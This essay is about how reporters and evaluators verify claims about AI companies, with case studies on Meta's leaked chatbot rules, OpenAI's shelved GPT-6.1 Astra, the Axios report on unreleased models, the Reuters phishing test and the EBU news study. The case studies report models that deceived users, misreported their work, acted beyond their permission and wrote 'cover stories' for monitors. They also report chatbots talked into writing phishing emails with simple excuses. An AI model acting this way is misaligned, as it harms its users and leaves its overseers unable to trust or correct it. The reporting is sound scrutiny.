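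It is uncertain how many more warnings the laws would produce. Ganz and Koch cite a figure of 40% for the share of fraud that whistleblowers expose in other industries. That is more than twice the share that Dyck and colleagues credited to employees, so the estimate depends heavily on which frauds one counts. The federal bill also lacks the financial rewards that seem to have encouraged healthcare employees to come forward, so its effect may be smaller.

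The authority that receives a warning also has to be able to act on it. If the researcher convinced California's Attorney General that the missing test broke SB 53, the state could sue the company for a fine but couldn't use SB 53 to take the model off the market.

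## How journalists verify claims about AI companies

Few laws in the United States protect an employee who takes a safety problem to a journalist, but some employees do it anyway. The journalist then has to check what the employee says, mainly by getting internal documents and confirming that they are genuine, finding other people who know about the same events, or testing the product. The exposure of Theranos involved all three methods.

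A genuine policy document is good evidence of what a company allowed, but it doesn't show how often anyone acted on the policy. Journalists can test a chatbot to see what it does, but they can't learn from the test whether the company approved the behavior. Insiders can explain decisions that nobody wrote down, although readers usually can't check their accounts.

### Authenticated documents

A reporter who receives a leaked document needs to know whether it is genuine, complete and still in force. She can compare it with documents she already trusts, ask a second insider about it, and ask the company about specific passages. The company's answer is often the best evidence, because the company knows whether it wrote the text and has no reason to claim an embarrassing forgery as its own. A refusal to comment proves very little, since companies also refuse to comment on false stories.

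In August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The document is more than 200 pages long and defines which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they train the bots. According to the Reuters report, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the rules let chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them.

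Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", but the list of people who had approved them makes that hard to believe. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version, so the public cannot check what it removed.

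The document alone couldn't show how often a chatbot had such a conversation with a child, and it included a caveat that its examples weren't necessarily ideal answers. But the Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Meta might have dismissed that behaviour as a malfunction if Reuters hadn't found written permission for something similar.

After the Reuters report, US senators quickly called for an investigation, and Senator Edward Markey cited its findings in a letter urging Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, a request he had first made two years earlier. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) valued the leak because, he wrote, such documents are some of the best available guides to how these systems can be expected to behave. A rulebook like Meta's shows what the company was aiming for, whereas a system card reports how a model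 did on certain tests.

A genuine document can still leave its authors' intentions unclear. In autumn 2026 a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately was leaked. The podcast host Rob Wiblin objected that it would make it very hard for the government to stop a dangerous training run. One clause lists the power of US states to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but nothing connects this clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law. As written, the states would keep the power. Wiblin thinks the draft was probably meant to take it away, because the clause would otherwise have no purpose. He may be right, but a reporter would need earlier drafts or a source who helped write the bill to establish this. Anthropic defended the bill in public and said it would rewrite the language on state law.

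### Corroborated sources

When there is no document to confirm a claim, a reporter usually finds at least two people with direct knowledge, asks each how they know, and makes sure that neither heard the story from the other. The reporter and normally an editor know who these sources are, but readers may see only a phrase like "people familiar with the matter". Before publication, the reporter puts the specific claims to the company, which can correct mistakes or confirm part of the story.

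Citing eight people familiar with the process, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers got less than a week for a new model, while GPT-4's testers had been given six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which confirmed that testing had become shorter and disputed only whether that was a problem. METR said publicly in the same month that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, so readers no longer had to rely only on anonymous sources.

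The Wall Street Journal had more help from OpenAI when it reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) separates what the Journal reported from what OpenAI confirmed. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope or on how it described its work to users.

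The Journal's own account was harsher, reporting that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. Jain and the Journal may have been describing the same test results. A model that falsely reports finishing a job could be lying or mistaken, and an outsider would need the transcripts to tell which.

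Jain also told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Journal didn't name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the drop was. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that CNBC confirmed the decision the same day. But CNBC also quoted a statement from Jain, so its report is good evidence of the decision but adds almost nothing about the tests.

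The most alarming of these reports is also the hardest to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to the article, many employees no longer believe such models can be released safely, and some insiders want the companies to stop training new ones.

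With this many sources, Mills is unlikely to be wrong about the mood inside the companies. But she gives only a total for the whole article, and doesn't say how many people support each claim or how many of them had seen a model hide its reasoning rather than heard about it from a colleague. Some of her sources on the internal debates work outside the two companies, although the headline refers only to employees.

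In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied the main claims. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Anthropic had already disclosed part of the story. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a company report from August about an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. But the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release. Mills's sources may have meant later models. Even so, Model 2 shows that a laboratory can keep its strongest model private for ordinary reasons, so the fact that a better model is unreleased is not in itself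 evidence that it is too dangerous to release.

The claims in these three reports differ a lot in how well outsiders could check them later:

| Report | Claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | OpenAI shortened its safety tests | Ask outside testers how long they had |
| Wall Street Journal | OpenAI dropped the October release | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Wall Street Journal | The model was more deceptive than its predecessor | Get the transcripts, or access to the shelved model |
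| Axios | Unreleased models are much more capable | Examine work that the companies publish from them, such as mathematical proofs |
| Axios | Some models disguise their reasoning | Test the models from inside the company |
| Axios | Many employees think the models can't be safely released | Run a confidential survey of the staff |

Mathematical proofs are unusually useful evidence for checking AI companies' claims because mathematicians can verify them without seeing the model. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician, working with an unreleased version of Claude, produced and presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Even a correct proof, however, would not show whether the model is under control.

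### Reuters' phishing test

Reporters can test a released chatbot without a source or the company's permission. Reuters did this in 2025 to find out whether chatbots would help criminals defraud older people through phishing, or tricking someone into clicking a malicious link or revealing private information. Carrier Management (2025) reprints the investigation with a note on its methods.

The reporters asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to write phishing emails. The chatbots mostly refused openly criminal requests, but all of them wrote deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple excuse, such as the user claiming to be a researcher or a novelist. OpenAI's GPT-5, then new, refused at first but complied when the tester added "Please help".

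Reuters then worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, to test whether the emails worked. They recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. A Harvard ethics committee approved the study, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. The reporters chose the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, and Heiding sent several of them to each volunteer. About 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link, which led to a page explaining the study.

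The test is strong evidence that the safeguards were easy to get round, because a few successes are enough to prove that. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the emails were. About 12 people clicked, so even if the sample were random, the true click rate could be from 6% to 19%. The reporters had also picked the best emails, as a criminal would.

Reuters compares the 11% of volunteers who clicked on the chatbots' phishing emails with the 5.8% of simulated phishing emails that succeeded in a large set of corporate tests. These figures don't show that the chatbots' emails were twice as effective, because the 5.8% is a share of emails and the 11% is a share of people who each received several. If every email had a 5.8% chance of success, someone who received two would click on at least one about 11% of the time, so the chatbots' emails may have been no better than the corporate ones.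 A fair comparison would have needed emails written by people, sent at random to some of the same volunteers. Heiding's earlier study with university students found that ChatGPT's emails could be just as effective as human ones.

Reuters said its study couldn't rank the chatbots. Two emails written by Grok, two by Meta AI and one by Claude drew clicks, while none by ChatGPT or DeepSeek did, but with so few clicks the difference could easily be luck. Reuters left Gemini out of the email study because there were too few volunteers.

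Reuters reporters found that a chatbot could refuse a request in one chat and comply with it in the next. Grok refused to write an email intended to take older people's life savings, then wrote it a few minutes later. A reporter who tries a prompt once may therefore judge a chatbot safe or unsafe by chance. An evaluator would send each request dozens of times and publish the refusal rate, which the Reuters article doesn't give.

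Google retrained Gemini after Reuters told the company about the results, but declined to describe the changes. Outsiders would have to try new prompts on other kinds of fraud to learn whether Google had fixed the general problem or only Gemini's responses to the requests Reuters had shown the company.

### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger test in 2025. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June, each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions, drawn from what audiences searched for, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers removed the assistants' names from the answers, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context and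 the separation of opinion from fact.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The EBU also published the counts behind its percentages, which makes it possible to work out more than the headline figures:

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Direct quotes (share of answers with quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
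| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |

Gemini looks by far the worst overall, but it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors (though its lead over Perplexity could be chance). Its main problem was sourcing. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as a serious source and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. The study didn't find that Gemini usually gets the news wrong, though someone who read only the 76% figure might conclude that.

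In the study, project teams reviewed every significant problem journalists had reported to make sure the evidence was clear. They don't appear to have reviewed in the same way the answers in which journalists had found no significant problem, so the process was more likely to remove false alarms than to catch problems journalists had missed.

The 45% figure depends heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A larger share of simple questions would have lowered the total. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own articles where possible, which few ordinary users do, and temporarily lifted the technical blocks that stop AI companies from accessing many of those articles. The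 figures describe the default models of mid-2025, which have since changed.

The BBC could also compare its results with those of its February 2025 study. The share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. This is a considerable improvement in a short time, but DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the newer study, described the progress since the first as minor. The broadcasters had a stake in the result. In the same report they asked for more control over how AI companies use their articles, and for regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' news in AI assistants. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but a test by someone who doesn't compete with AI assistants for readers would be valuable.

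### Who discovered the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. This capability claim would be impressive if the model had done most of the thinking. The New York Times examined the claim in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

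Claude may still have helped, so the group's statement doesn't refute Anthropic's. But it does change what the discovery shows about the model, because finding a pattern in public data without guidance takes more ability than completing an idea specialists have worked on for years.

The Times could establish who had worked on the enzymes by asking scientists, which an evaluator running standard tests would have had no reason to do. But interviews can't measure how much Claude contributed. To measure that, an evaluator could give Claude only what was public before the collaboration, see whether it proposes the same system, and then repeat the test with the Copenhagen findings included. The test would need a version of Claude whose training data ended before the announcement.

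### Anonymous sources and their motives

Readers can't question an anonymous source the way an evaluator can repeat a test. Reporters can reduce this problem by explaining how each source knows what they claim, and by saying how many sources support each important claim rather than the article as a whole. They can also ask sources for details that someone else could check, such as "testers had less than a week" rather than "executives are out of touch".

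Sources also have their own motives. An employee who thinks that all frontier training should stop has a reason to pass on only the worst results. Now that Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, a source could even have a financial stake in the story. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading on the day of the Axios report. It doesn't claim that the report caused the fall, and there is no evidence that anyone leaked for profit. A reporter can guard against selective leaks by asking for the whole document and interviewing people who disagree with the source.

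Companies release information selectively too. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios that it was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's position that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. The comparison made OpenAI look like the more cautious company, which was unusual. The news was true, and unflattering in other ways, but OpenAI chose which outlet to tell and when.

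A reporter who depends on such exclusives may hesitate to publish something that would end them. Axios published Mills's report three months later, so the exclusive evidently didn't keep the outlet silent. The best protection is probably sources that the company doesn't control. Competition among outlets also helps, because a company that cuts off one reporter can't easily cut off all of them.

Wiblin argues that this kind of scrutiny has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because AI companies fear that their own staff will see them as the bad guys. If he's right, a report can influence a company even when no regulator acts on it, whether or not the report is accurate.

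### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Some news organisations also have deals or legal disputes with the AI companies they cover. The Financial Times licensed its articles to OpenAI in April 2024, and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, did the same a month later. Reuters signed a deal with Meta that October. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund Axios's expansion into four more American cities. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. In June 2025 the BBC threatened to sue Perplexity, one of the four companies whose assistants it was testing.

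Outlets have a reason to go easy on AI companies they have deals with and to look for damaging facts about those they are suing. The published record is fairly reassuring about the deals. The Financial Times reported on OpenAI's rushed tests a year after signing with the company, and Reuters exposed Meta's rules ten months after signing with Meta. But readers don't see the stories that editors drop, as with the tests that a laboratory decides not to publish.

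Outlets should disclose these links in the relevant articles and keep the people who negotiate deals away from editorial decisions. Readers can also look for agreement between outlets with opposite interests. The Times, which had sued OpenAI, and the Journal, whose owner was selling it articles, have both published damaging reports about safety at the company. Publishing documents and data helps most, because readers can then check the evidence without having to trust the newsroom. ProPublica's critics found a mistake in its COMPAS data because ProPublica had published the data.

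### How errors spread

Most people learn of an investigation from articles about it, which can lose important details. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* repeats claims from Axios, with clear attribution but no confirmation of its own. A reader who sees the same story on five websites may still think that five newsrooms have confirmed it. Representative Greg Casar responded by calling for the public to hear "directly from these employees", although Mills hadn't said how many of her sources were employees.

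Model names also cause confusion. Mint's article on the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra often shortens the name to "Astra" and then cites AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, the older model that OpenAI had already released. A hurried reader could easily conclude that AISI had tested the shelved model. Much of the press made a similar mistake with the ARC-AGI-3 scores by comparing results from two different harnesses. IBTimes UK wrote that its material gave no date or model names for the Hugging Face break-in, but a quick search would have turned up the dates, which OpenAI had published three months earlier.

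Reporters could avoid many of these errors by giving the exact model version, the date of the test and the source of every figure, and by asking an evaluator to read the technical paragraphs before publication. The evaluator shouldn't have a contract with the company in the story, or should at least disclose any contract they do have.

### Dividing the work with evaluators

Reporters are good at finding claims worth testing, but evaluators are better at testing them. For example, evaluators could test the Axios claim about "cover stories". Mills's sources say that some models write reasoning that conceals how they reached an answer, but readers can't tell how often this happens or whether the sources interpreted it correctly.

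An evaluator with access to the model could ask it many questions twice, with and without a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Other evaluators could try to reproduce the share of such cases. These omissions wouldn't prove that the model meant to deceive anyone, because a model may also leave out an influence unintentionally. To look for deception, the evaluator could compare the model's reports of what it did with logs of its actions, and check whether false reports become more common when the truth would have bad consequences for the model.

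OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 put evaluators in a reasonable position to do some of this checking, but they also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. A reporter isn't bound by that rule but can't run the unreleased model. The reporter only needs to publish a claim specific enough for an evaluator to test. They don't need to cooperate in private, and doing so could lead to the evaluator losing its access and an employee being fired.

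Evaluators can also give reporters questions to investigate. METR couldn't explain why many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped at the same moment. More analysis of the transcripts may never settle this, but a reporter could look for someone at OpenAI who remembers whether anyone shut the agents down.
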